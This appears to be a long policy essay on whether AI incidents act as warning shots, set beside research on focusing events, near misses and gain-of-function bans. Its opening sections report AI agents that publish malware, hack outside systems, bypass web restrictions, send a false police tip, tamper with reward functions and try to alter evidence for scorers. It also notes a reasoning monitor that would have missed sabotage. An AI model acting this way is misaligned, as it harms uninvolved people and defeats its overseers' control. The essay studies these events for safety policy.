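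On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. Its researchers had rerun the episodes from various points, changing the evidence the model saw to see whether it would act differently. In the case that worried them most, Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems had installed it. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the model without the task's history, and those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

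Anthropic concluded that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified what they were doing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The mix varied by model. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model broke off its attack once it realised that the systems were real, but it kept going in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck.

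Anthropic had reported milder forms of both kinds of misalignment in earlier models. It found no sign that the models hid evidence or had any goal beyond solving the exercise. But its testing before release had not shown that the problem was this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

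It took weeks of experiments to show that something was wrong with the model as well as with the test's containment. The July reports alone would have supported the view that such failures only teach lessons about security practice, since nobody outside would have been harmed if the test had been sealed off properly. The UK AI Security Institute's tests support the later diagnosis. The Institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, and the model still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

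Anthropic disclosed milder incidents on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions on data and on its own web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the hacking tests.

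In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. This looks mainly like a hygiene failure, because somebody had let the model practise on live websites. Getting around a restriction is more likely to reflect the goals a model has learned. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic told the police almost twelve weeks later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Such delays in telling the people affected make it hard to learn quickly from failures.

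Anthropic also ran an experiment on where such behaviour comes from, summarised in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside companies and tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce behaviour like that seen in July, but it doesn't prove that it did so then. Anthropic also could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

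### Fixing the container and fixing the model

The companies announced both kinds of remedy after each failure.

| | Deployment hygiene | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o's sycophancy** | Rollback; sycophancy tests; power to block a launch over a model's behaviour | Changes to training to discourage sycophancy |
| **The Hugging Face attack** | Stronger protections during tests; closer monitoring of internal testing | Further alignment work, with little detail at first |
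| **The Claude incidents** | Pauses; stronger isolation; monitors that block actions in real time; clear limits in every prompt; no live web access in internal evaluations | Repair or removal of training environments that reward cheating; more alignment training |

The hygiene remedies were quicker to put in place and easier to check. Within about a month, Anthropic had paused its outside partners' hacking tests and some of its own training, built a monitor that could stop a run, and resumed most of the work. OpenAI had also paused some model work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In October, Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). In its first statement, OpenAI listed alignment as something to strengthen, along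 with protections and monitoring, but didn't explain how (quoted in Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026).

Much of Anthropic's alignment work predated the incidents. In February 2026 it discarded three days of one model's training after noticing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. The company suspects this effort prevented worse incidents, which is plausible but hard to verify. It also admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

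Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every test is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way out of the exercise. This is good practice in testing, and in training it also affects what the model learns, since a task that a model can pass only by cheating rewards only cheating.

### What the attack caused and what merely followed it

The clearest consequence of the Hugging Face attack is that Anthropic looked for the same problem. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted the search, which uncovered Anthropic's own incidents nine days later. Those findings led to the pauses and new monitors in August. In October, further disclosures by Anthropic prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

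The attack also led directly to California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The link between the incidents and the increased use of outside assessors is a little less direct. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR to investigate its four incidents. On 15 October, it announced a broader arrangement that gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The summer's incidents very probably sped up the move to outside assessors, since they showed how little an outsider could learn in six days under a narrow agreement. But AI companies had used outside testers for years, and some of this might have happened anyway.

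On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The immediate cause was these faults in the new model rather than the attack. The attack may have made OpenAI less willing to tolerate them, and the second fault seems similar to what happened in the attack, but we would need to know whether OpenAI would have released a model with the same results in June. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

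The attack's influence is least certain in diplomacy. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that experts had called for more dialogue between the two countries in the days after OpenAI's disclosure, and an incident channel would be a natural response to the attack. It is therefore plausible that the attack influenced the announcement, but the order of events doesn't prove it. The American government was already worried about what advanced models could do to national security. In June, before the attack, President Trump had signed an order creating a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models before their release.

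### Harm, attention and information

GPT-4o has been accused of contributing to several deaths, and even a slight tendency to say the wrong thing could have reached more than a million at-risk people each week. The attack on Hugging Face caused a serious breach and a difficult clean-up, but no reported injuries. If attention depended mainly on harm, GPT-4o would have been by far the bigger warning about AI.

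Both cases got plenty of attention, but people saw them as different problems. Families, lawyers and journalists treated GPT-4o as a dangerous product, especially for teenagers and people in mental distress. The Associated Press described the Hugging Face attack as a told-you-so moment for researchers who had warned about existential risk, and Soares used it to argue that companies should stop making models smarter. The attack drew attention because it resembled something people already feared, but that resemblance made others suspicious. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that investors take OpenAI's stories about dangerous models as evidence that the models are powerful, and that the company needed to raise money.

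Harm helps outsiders learn the facts, because a bereaved family can sue and a court can order a company to hand over documents. Failures that hurt nobody are easier to keep quiet. According to Booth, California and New York require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents only when there is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell below that threshold, so the public learned how OpenAI's agents had behaved largely because OpenAI chose to publish it and give investigators access.

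The July incidents nevertheless revealed more about the alignment of capable systems. The two failures are similar in that GPT-4o learned to earn approval and the agents tried to earn a passing score, whether or not they had done what the approval or score was supposed to measure. But GPT-4o needed no understanding of its training to flatter people, and it did not try to hide what it was doing. The agents worked out what they thought the scorer would check, shared their conclusions and tried to alter the evidence. Developers could have studied flattery for years without learning how a system behaves once it can do these things.

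## Do large harms lead governments and developers to act?

AI companies paused some of their work and tightened their monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. But that is only one case, and the companies were already worried about losing control of their models. Governments and other industries have faced many more disasters, and researchers have studied how they responded.

### Focusing events

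In policy research, a focusing event is a sudden harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984. He thought governments change policy when a pressing problem, a workable solution and a favourable political mood occur at the same time. This is unusual because officials have far more problems than they have time to address, but a disaster can make one problem a priority.

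Thomas Birkland later tightened the definition so that researchers could test it. In his version, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or shows that harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on one place or community. Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much effect one will have. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies his definition to COVID-19.

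Some large harms have led to major changes in policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed aviation security around the world. American school shootings get enormous attention but don't often change policy. On such a divisive issue, each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem and crowd out the other side's.

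A single event is usually not enough to bring about reform. According to DeLeo and colleagues, opportunities for reform tend to open after experience has accumulated, and they close when the public and the media lose interest. Even a new law doesn't prove anyone has learned much, since it may only increase funding for existing programmes.

By Birkland's definition, some disasters with weak AI systems would get much more attention than others, and the amount of harm would only partly explain the difference. Knight Capital's 45 minutes of runaway trading fits the definition well. Robodebt does not, although it harmed far more people, because the false debts went out over several years to people who mostly didn't know each other. Harm from a chatbot is similarly spread out, and the company may know about it long before the public does.

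COVID-19 doesn't fit the definition either, because American officials had weeks of warning, the harm was global, and health agencies knew about the virus before most of the public did. It still got attention. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the New York Times and in the record of congressional debates from 1995 to 2020, and found that COVID-19 had a larger effect on both than SARS, Ebola, bird flu or swine flu. Between March and August 2020, Congress passed 11 laws in response, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws dealt with the pandemic's effects and didn't try to prevent another one. It was early to expect prevention while the pandemic was still going on, but the case shows that governments can act on a huge scale without dealing with the cause.

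### Do countries reform after disasters?

If disasters generally led to reform, countries that had just had unusually bad ones should reform more than the rest. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 85 countries, using governments' ratings of their own progress on 22 activities in a United Nations plan for reducing disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study compared the change in each country's average rating between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the disasters it had suffered in the first period, measured by the number of events, deaths and people affected, and by economic losses. Each measure was relative to the country's own long-term average, since a storm that is exceptional in one country may be routine in another.

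About three quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with worse disasters did not report more of it. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative. The result was similar with a 10-year or a 40-year average, and it did not depend on a country's starting score.

Individual countries differed a lot. Chile's economic losses were about 5.5 times its 30-year average, and it reported the second-largest improvement. Japan reported no change, although its losses were 3.4 times its average and included those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which caused the Fukushima nuclear accident.

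These ratings are crude, because officials graded their own governments and one very good law might barely change an average of 22 activities. Natural hazards also differ from AI failures, where a developer can be sued or a system recalled. The study is good evidence that severe harm does not reliably produce reform, but it can't show that harm never does, and Chile may be a case where it did. Nohrstedt and colleagues think the results fit what researchers know about institutional inertia. After a disaster, leaders may want to restore order and reassure people that the existing system works, and recovery may use up the money that prevention needs.

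### Rocket makers and airlines

Organisations seem to learn better when they suffer the loss themselves. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, studied the makers and operators of space rockets because failed launches are hard to hide and fairly common. It examined more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not.

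Organisations also retained lessons from failures for longer than lessons from successes. Madsen and Desai used a statistical model to estimate how quickly old experience stops improving performance. They estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, about 70% of the knowledge from a failure would remain after three years, compared with 4% from a success.

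NASA responded more strongly to a space shuttle disaster than to an earlier near miss. In 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission went ahead safely, and NASA did little in response. In early 2003, foam struck Columbia, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. NASA suspended flights, and an investigation recommended 29 changes. Desai argues that NASA responded differently because it considered the first flight a success and the second a failure (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

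Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found a similar pattern among airlines, which improved their safety procedures after their own accidents and after those of other airlines (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, The Daily Universe, 2016). After near misses, they did so only when there were obvious signs of serious danger. Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. If airlines still overlook near misses that seem harmless, other industries probably overlook more of them.

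These studies are the best evidence for the hopeful view, because they show organisations changing what they do after serious failures. But a company that loses a rocket loses its own product, and customers will hesitate to buy another launch until it finds the fault. An AI company's model can harm other people while still working well for its customers. The rocket results are therefore more relevant to failures that cost the developer a lot of money, for example by leading to a lawsuit or a product's withdrawal. The results may also overstate how much organisations learn, since those that gave up after a failure couldn't fail again.

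### Why near misses reassure people

Near misses often make people feel safer, although they ought to be ideal warnings because they reveal a danger without causing the harm.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Some read that the manager's mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that only luck had saved it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both much higher than the one whose mission had failed. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt the danger was lower, although they did not necessarily reduce their estimate of the probability of failure.

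Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from feeling safer after a near miss. Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later asked members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters about floods and hurricanes. In both groups, people who had escaped damage by chance chose less flood insurance, and sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

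Some reassurance is reasonable, because surviving a danger is slight evidence that it is small. Suppose engineers think a foam strike will destroy a shuttle either one time in ten or one time in a hundred, and consider the two rates equally likely (the numbers are invented). A single harmless strike should lower the probability they give the higher rate from 50% to about 48%. But if they had not known that foam could come off at all, the same flight should make them much more worried overall.

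How people respond to an event depends partly on how they interpret it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) reports experiments in which people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In *Close encounters*, Dillon contrasts this with seeing a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, for instance because some harm was visible. People who saw it that way were more likely to take precautions.

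Most AI near misses can be described as a success or as a failure of safety measures. When an AI agent escapes its sandbox and staff stop it, the company can say that its monitoring worked or that its sandbox failed. Both may be true, but the company is more comfortable saying that its monitoring worked, and it is usually the first to describe the event in public. A near miss will alarm people only if somebody explains what almost went wrong.

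### Getting used to failure

Repeated near misses can also change what an organisation considers normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals in its booster rockets after earlier flights. Each safe return made a little more damage seem acceptable. Madsen recommends that airlines look for events they once thought unacceptable but have stopped worrying about because they happen so often.

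The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks this will happen with AI. His example is Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in early 2023. Everyone knew Sydney could not carry out its threats, so people found them funny, and Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. By the time later models could imitate Sydney on request, hardly anyone was interested. Branwen argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so people who say they will worry once there is one are saying only that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. He thinks a failed attempt by a weak system will look clumsy and perhaps even endearing, so these people will always be able to dismiss it.

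This is a strong objection to relying on harmless failures. Defining a warning shot by the reasons it gives people, rather than by whether they change their minds, avoids the circularity but doesn't make anyone pay attention. Large harm helps get their attention, because nobody would treat a weak system's failure as endearing if it killed several hundred people. They would still have to work out that an AI system was responsible, which might take months if the deaths occurred in several hospitals and at first looked like equipment faults.

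AI failures are reported often enough that people could get used to them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, recorded 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A separate count by the OECD reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The totals differ so much that they must depend heavily on what each organisation counts.

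Williams and Scurrell think the yearly figures are severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires them to report only very serious cases. The increase may reflect wider use of AI or better reporting, so it doesn't show that systems are becoming less safe. It also doesn't show whether people care less about each new incident. Repeated failures could make people less alarmed, as they did with Sydney, or they could build up the experience that often comes before reform. Which happens probably depends on whether people see the failures as one problem or as hundreds of unrelated ones.

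### Public opinion before and after an accident

The American Automobile Association's regular surveys about self-driving cars offer a fairly direct test. In late 2017, 63% of American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash, 73% said so. The figure was still 71% the following January, so the alarm lasted for most of a year. A driver using Tesla's automated steering also died in March 2018, and the surveys can't separate the effects of the two crashes.

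A well-publicised accident does not always increase public concern. In January 2023, 68% of drivers said they were afraid of self-driving cars. A year later, after the Cruise accident of October 2023, 66% did. Perhaps fear did not rise because the pedestrian survived, or because people who were already afraid had little reason to change their answer.

Concern can also rise without a disaster. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in December 2022, and 52% in August 2023. No large accident happened in between, but ChatGPT became popular and prominent researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction. Anyone comparing polls from before and after an AI incident therefore has to account for other news. Kingdon thought a change in public opinion was only one of the things a government needs before it acts.

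### The argument from COVID-19

The best-known argument that warnings will not lead to action is about the pandemic. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posting as So8res (2022), recalled telling effective altruists in early 2021 to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks. His reason was that it would be a practice run for AI.

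Soares's test case was gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities and can make them more dangerous. Some scientists do it to learn how a pandemic might start, and critics fear that an accident could start one. Soares thought that a ban should have been fairly easy. COVID-19 had cost trillions of dollars and killed many millions of people, which made it a huge warning about pandemics whether or not the virus came from a laboratory. Governments paid for much of the research, and he thought that only a handful of researchers who found it interesting were pushing for it. With AI, enormous commercial interests favour going ahead, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He argued that if governments could not coordinate to ban gain-of-function research after a real disaster, they would not manage to coordinate on AI.

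By October 2022, Soares thought that people who had tried to change policy had achieved approximately nothing. The American government was still funding the research, and Congress had dropped about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main spending bill.

Soares considered two replies. The first was that AI might need only small or imprecise government action, which he found hard to understand. The second was that the people giving good advice were new to policy and would be more senior by the next crisis. He had more sympathy for this reply, but he thought anyone relying on it had to explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

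Kokotajlo replied that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at another, even if the first is harder. COVID-19 was only one example, so he thought there was still some hope, perhaps 10%, that governments would respond sensibly to AI, especially after warning shots. He wanted someone to look for the best examples of governments handling hard problems well, and suggested the Y2K bug and the ban on biological weapons.

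Other commenters also cited the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Many countries had strong reasons to want a bomb, so limiting how many got one was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. If so, governments have already failed at an easier task and succeeded at a harder one, as Kokotajlo said they could. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and had the power to pressure them. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the United States and China both deciding that some kinds of AI were too risky. One commenter thought a conspicuous warning shot might give them a reason to do so.

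Most other examples were less encouraging. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, recalled research by Anders Sandberg that found things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern war, manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer with equally good alternatives, and few people wanted to clone humans. Advanced AI, by contrast, is useful and can be very profitable.

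### Are developers the real audience?

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, two alignment researchers, replied that Soares was focusing on the wrong audience. Hubinger wasn't sure that warning shots would ever occur, but if they did, he mainly hoped they would change the behaviour of companies that already took AI risk seriously, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah expected a warning shot to make it clear that the risk was real, which would bring more people into alignment research and make it easier to persuade companies to use particular safety techniques. He agreed that a warning shot could not replace such techniques.

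Two other commenters estimated how likely warning shots are and how much they would help. Thomas Larsen put the probability of a warning shot below 10%. If one came, he gave an 80% chance that it would lead to more work on alignment and more caution about capabilities, and a further 70% chance that this would be enough. Together, these estimates imply about a 56% chance of a good outcome if a warning shot happens. Eli Lifland put the probability of a warning shot at 75% but expected far less benefit from one. He gave a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they would then have enough influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that carrying it out would make the difference between disaster and a good future. Together, these imply that a warning shot, if it happens, has less than a 1% chance of making that difference.

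The two estimates measure slightly different things, because Lifland counted only cases that would otherwise have ended badly. Still, most of the gap comes from the last step, which is whether a useful reaction would be enough. Larsen put the chance of that at 70% and Lifland at 5%. They disagreed less about whether a useful reaction would happen at all, which Larsen put at 80% and Lifland at about 18%.

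Larsen also predicted that OpenAI would move most of its resources into alignment research. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered to bet against this. Events since July 2026 partly support Hubinger and Shah, because AI companies reacted, and faster than most legislatures could have. But the measures they announced, such as pauses lasting weeks, new monitors and outside assessors, are much smaller than the shift Larsen expected.

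A developer can act quickly because it needs nobody's permission. But its decisions don't bind other developers, and it can reverse them just as freely when a rival gets ahead. Developers may be better placed to respond to a warning about how to test and monitor models, but governments probably have to be involved if the right response is for everyone to slow down.

### The ban that came later

The American government has since done much of what Soares said it had failed to do. *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes an executive order that President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, or wherever oversight was inadequate, and to suspend funding for it at home until there was a new policy. Two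 days later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped accepting new applications for this work.

The order also replaced a Biden administration reform, published in May 2024, that would have tightened the review of such research from 6 May 2025, the day after Trump signed. The White House science office was supposed to revise or replace the Biden rules within 120 days, but it took more than a year. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the government released the new policy on 28 July 2026, and work that the NIH had paused in June 2025 stayed suspended while agencies wrote detailed guidance.

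The policy, dated 20 July (United States Government, 2026), prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks any of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of achieving one. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to transmit, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. If a project only might lead to such an outcome, an independent body must confirm that it falls outside the ban before an agency can fund it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal money for up to five years.

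The ban is partial because it mostly leaves out work done purely on computers and only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. In a footnote, the United States Government acknowledges that stopping all such research by American organisations would take a new law. The policy also encourages other countries to stop, but can't require them to.

The ban weakens Soares's argument, because his main evidence was that governments had done almost nothing. It also supports Kokotajlo's warning against drawing a large conclusion from one case, since that case turned out to be unfinished. But Soares was asking for global bans or something equally good, and a limit on one government's spending is much less than that.

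It is also unclear how much the pandemic contributed to the 2025 order. The United States had already paused funding for some of this research in 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other pathogens at federal laboratories, and it lifted the pause in 2017. Those accidents killed nobody, yet they led to a similar measure much faster. COVID-19, and especially the suspicion that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, made the research far more prominent and very probably contributed to the order. But the order's timing seems to have depended more on a change of president, which fits Kingdon's view that action on a problem has to wait for the right political moment.

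The order came about five years after the pandemic began, and the final policy came more than six years after. This isn't unusual, since campaigners often expect a major reform to take six to ten years. If a dangerous AI system followed the first major AI disaster by only a year or two, a response on that schedule would come too late. But most of the delay was in reaching a decision. The NIH acted on the order two days after the president signed it. A government that had agreed in advance what it would do after a serious AI failure could therefore respond much faster than it did to COVID-19.

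The American government's success in restricting gain-of-function research is also little evidence that governments could restrict AI, which would be harder. The government could restrict gain-of-function research by refusing to fund it, and few companies stood to lose much money. Private investors fund most advanced AI, so a government would have to forbid companies to build something they expect to profit from, and persuade rival countries to do the same. Soares can no longer cite gain-of-function research as something the American government failed to restrict, but his reasons for thinking that AI would be harder to restrict still apply.

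## Does the response address the later danger?

A government can respond quickly and forcefully to an AI disaster and still do little about a later system that people cannot control. A law about dosing programs, for example, would not limit the capabilities of the next models that AI companies build.

### Why a clear disaster will probably involve a weaker system

On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this mismatch is almost unavoidable. A superintelligence that meant to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake and leave people a last chance to shut it down. Any disaster that people survive and learn from will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People will look for the cause in that system, and their remedy may well have nothing to do with superintelligence.

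The response to a warning shot could even speed up the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a terrorist who makes a bioweapon with an AI model's help. AI companies might respond that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that governments must let them hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics.

It would be reasonable to want better defences after such an attack, but much of what protects people from a pandemic, such as mask stockpiles, better ventilation and testing sewage for new viruses, does not require a smarter model. A government could pay for all of it and still restrict frontier AI. The worry is that companies selling AI models will be better at getting a frightened government's attention than suppliers of these other protections.

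Fear of a rival can have the same effect. AI Impacts uses the term "Sputnik moment" for an event in which a country discovers that a competitor has a technology it lacks and decides it must do something. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States founded NASA within a year and spent heavily on science. If the first major AI disaster is an attack by a hostile state, the country attacked may well conclude that it needs to catch up.

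How far the response fails to address the later danger depends on how much weaker the system is. The flight-control program on the 737 MAX and the agents that attacked Hugging Face are both much weaker than a superintelligence, but the agents had at least some of the faults that people fear in later systems, and the companies' response dealt partly with alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for an exception, in which an international coalition is already working on alignment with tight monitoring when one of its systems gets smarter than expected and nearly escapes. People might learn from that, but no such coalition exists.

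Some evidence suggests that a large death toll would do little to change the minds of informed sceptics. In a study from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe put the chance at about 0.1%. They expected to raise it only to 0.25% if a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. They expected to raise it to 1% if evaluators found a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, even though nobody would have died. People are not very good at predicting how they will react to a catastrophe, but these sceptics seem to have judged the evidence by what it revealed about the system, which is roughly what someone using the likelihood ratio would do.

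### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In 2026, researchers who want a halt to development of more capable general AI proposed eight conditions that an event must meet to lead to effective action against superintelligence. They applied most of these conditions to several possible events, including a cyberattack on critical infrastructure by people using AI.

| Condition | What it requires | An attack on critical infrastructure |
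|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | The event is plausible | Hackers have already done this without AI agents, which make it easier, though AI may also help defenders |
| **Timely** | It comes while prevention is still possible | It could happen soon |
| **Visceral** | It makes a strong impression | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| **Sudden** | Its effects arrive over a short period | Less so if attacks get worse gradually |
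| **Unexpected** | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Doubtful, since experts and films have warned of it for years |
| **Attributed to AI** | People believe AI was materially involved | Fairly likely, since an agent's speed can give it away |
| **Backlash** | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful, since AI is also useful for defence |
| **Response available** | A worked-out policy has advocates in position | Depends on earlier preparation |

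Earlier cyberattacks suggest that this sort of event is more visceral when it disrupts more people's lives. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and the following year they briefly took a substation near Kyiv offline. These attacks were sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States, and demanded a ransom. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution and paid them $4.4 million. Drivers queued for fuel, prices jumped and the White House got involved. Because of this wider disruption, the attack became much better known than the ones in Ukraine, though it was simpler.

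Colonial Pipeline also shows that such attention tends to go to the security of whatever was attacked. About three weeks after the shutdown, the American agency responsible for pipeline security ordered operators to report cyberattacks, and it added further security requirements that summer. This was a sensible response. If an AI agent had done the hacking, officials would have had a reason to look at AI companies too, but the companies could have replied that the same abilities make AI crucial for defence. Anthropic made this argument about Claude in 2025, when it revealed that hackers had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign. The argument would get weaker if the defences kept failing. If a hostile state carried out an attack during a wider crisis, people would probably be angry at that state and not at the technology.

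An event can be likely to meet each of the eight conditions and still be unlikely to meet them all. If it had an 80% chance of meeting each one, and the conditions were independent, it would have only about a 17% chance of meeting all eight. The true figure would be higher because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a sudden event is more likely to be visceral.

The conditions also depend on a particular view of what a good response is. Someone who thinks AI-assisted defence is the right response to cyberattacks would not call for a backlash. The attribution condition requires only that people believe AI was responsible, whether or not it was. The framework can help predict whether an event will lead to restrictions on AI, but it does not test whether the event justifies them.

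### A drug law written for something else

The American drug law of 1962 is a famous case of a reform that passed because of a disaster but had been proposed for other reasons. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought that patients were paying too much and that advertisements misled them, according to *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, a history by the FDA, the American drug regulator. His bill did not get enough support in the Senate.

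Then Americans learned about thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries had given to pregnant women for morning sickness. Thousands of children had been born with missing or shortened limbs. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug because the evidence of its safety was too weak. But the company seeking approval had already distributed it to 1,200 American doctors, and about 20,000 patients took it in an unregulated trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA linked the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States.

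Kefauver reintroduced his bill with provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent another thalidomide disaster, and both houses of Congress passed it unanimously. Mikami (2017) points out in *Orphans in the Market* that most of the provisions meant to increase price competition were gone by then.

The law only partly addressed the causes of the disaster. Its best-known provision requires companies to prove that a drug works, but thalidomide did work as a sedative. Other provisions were much more relevant. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days, and it could send unapproved drugs to qualified researchers if it labelled them as experimental. The new law required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug, notify the agency before starting trials, and get the consent of the people they tested the drug on.

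*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* is much more critical of the law, which it treats as a product of panic that entrenched animal testing. Thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most, so tests on them could have missed the danger. This is a good objection to relying on those tests, but the rules about approval and consent do not depend on them. The law also had drawbacks unrelated to thalidomide. Mikami reports that when the FDA asked companies to register the drugs they were already testing, the companies withdrew a quarter of them. Drugs for rare diseases were often not worth the expense of the new trials, and Congress did not pass a law to encourage their development until 1983.

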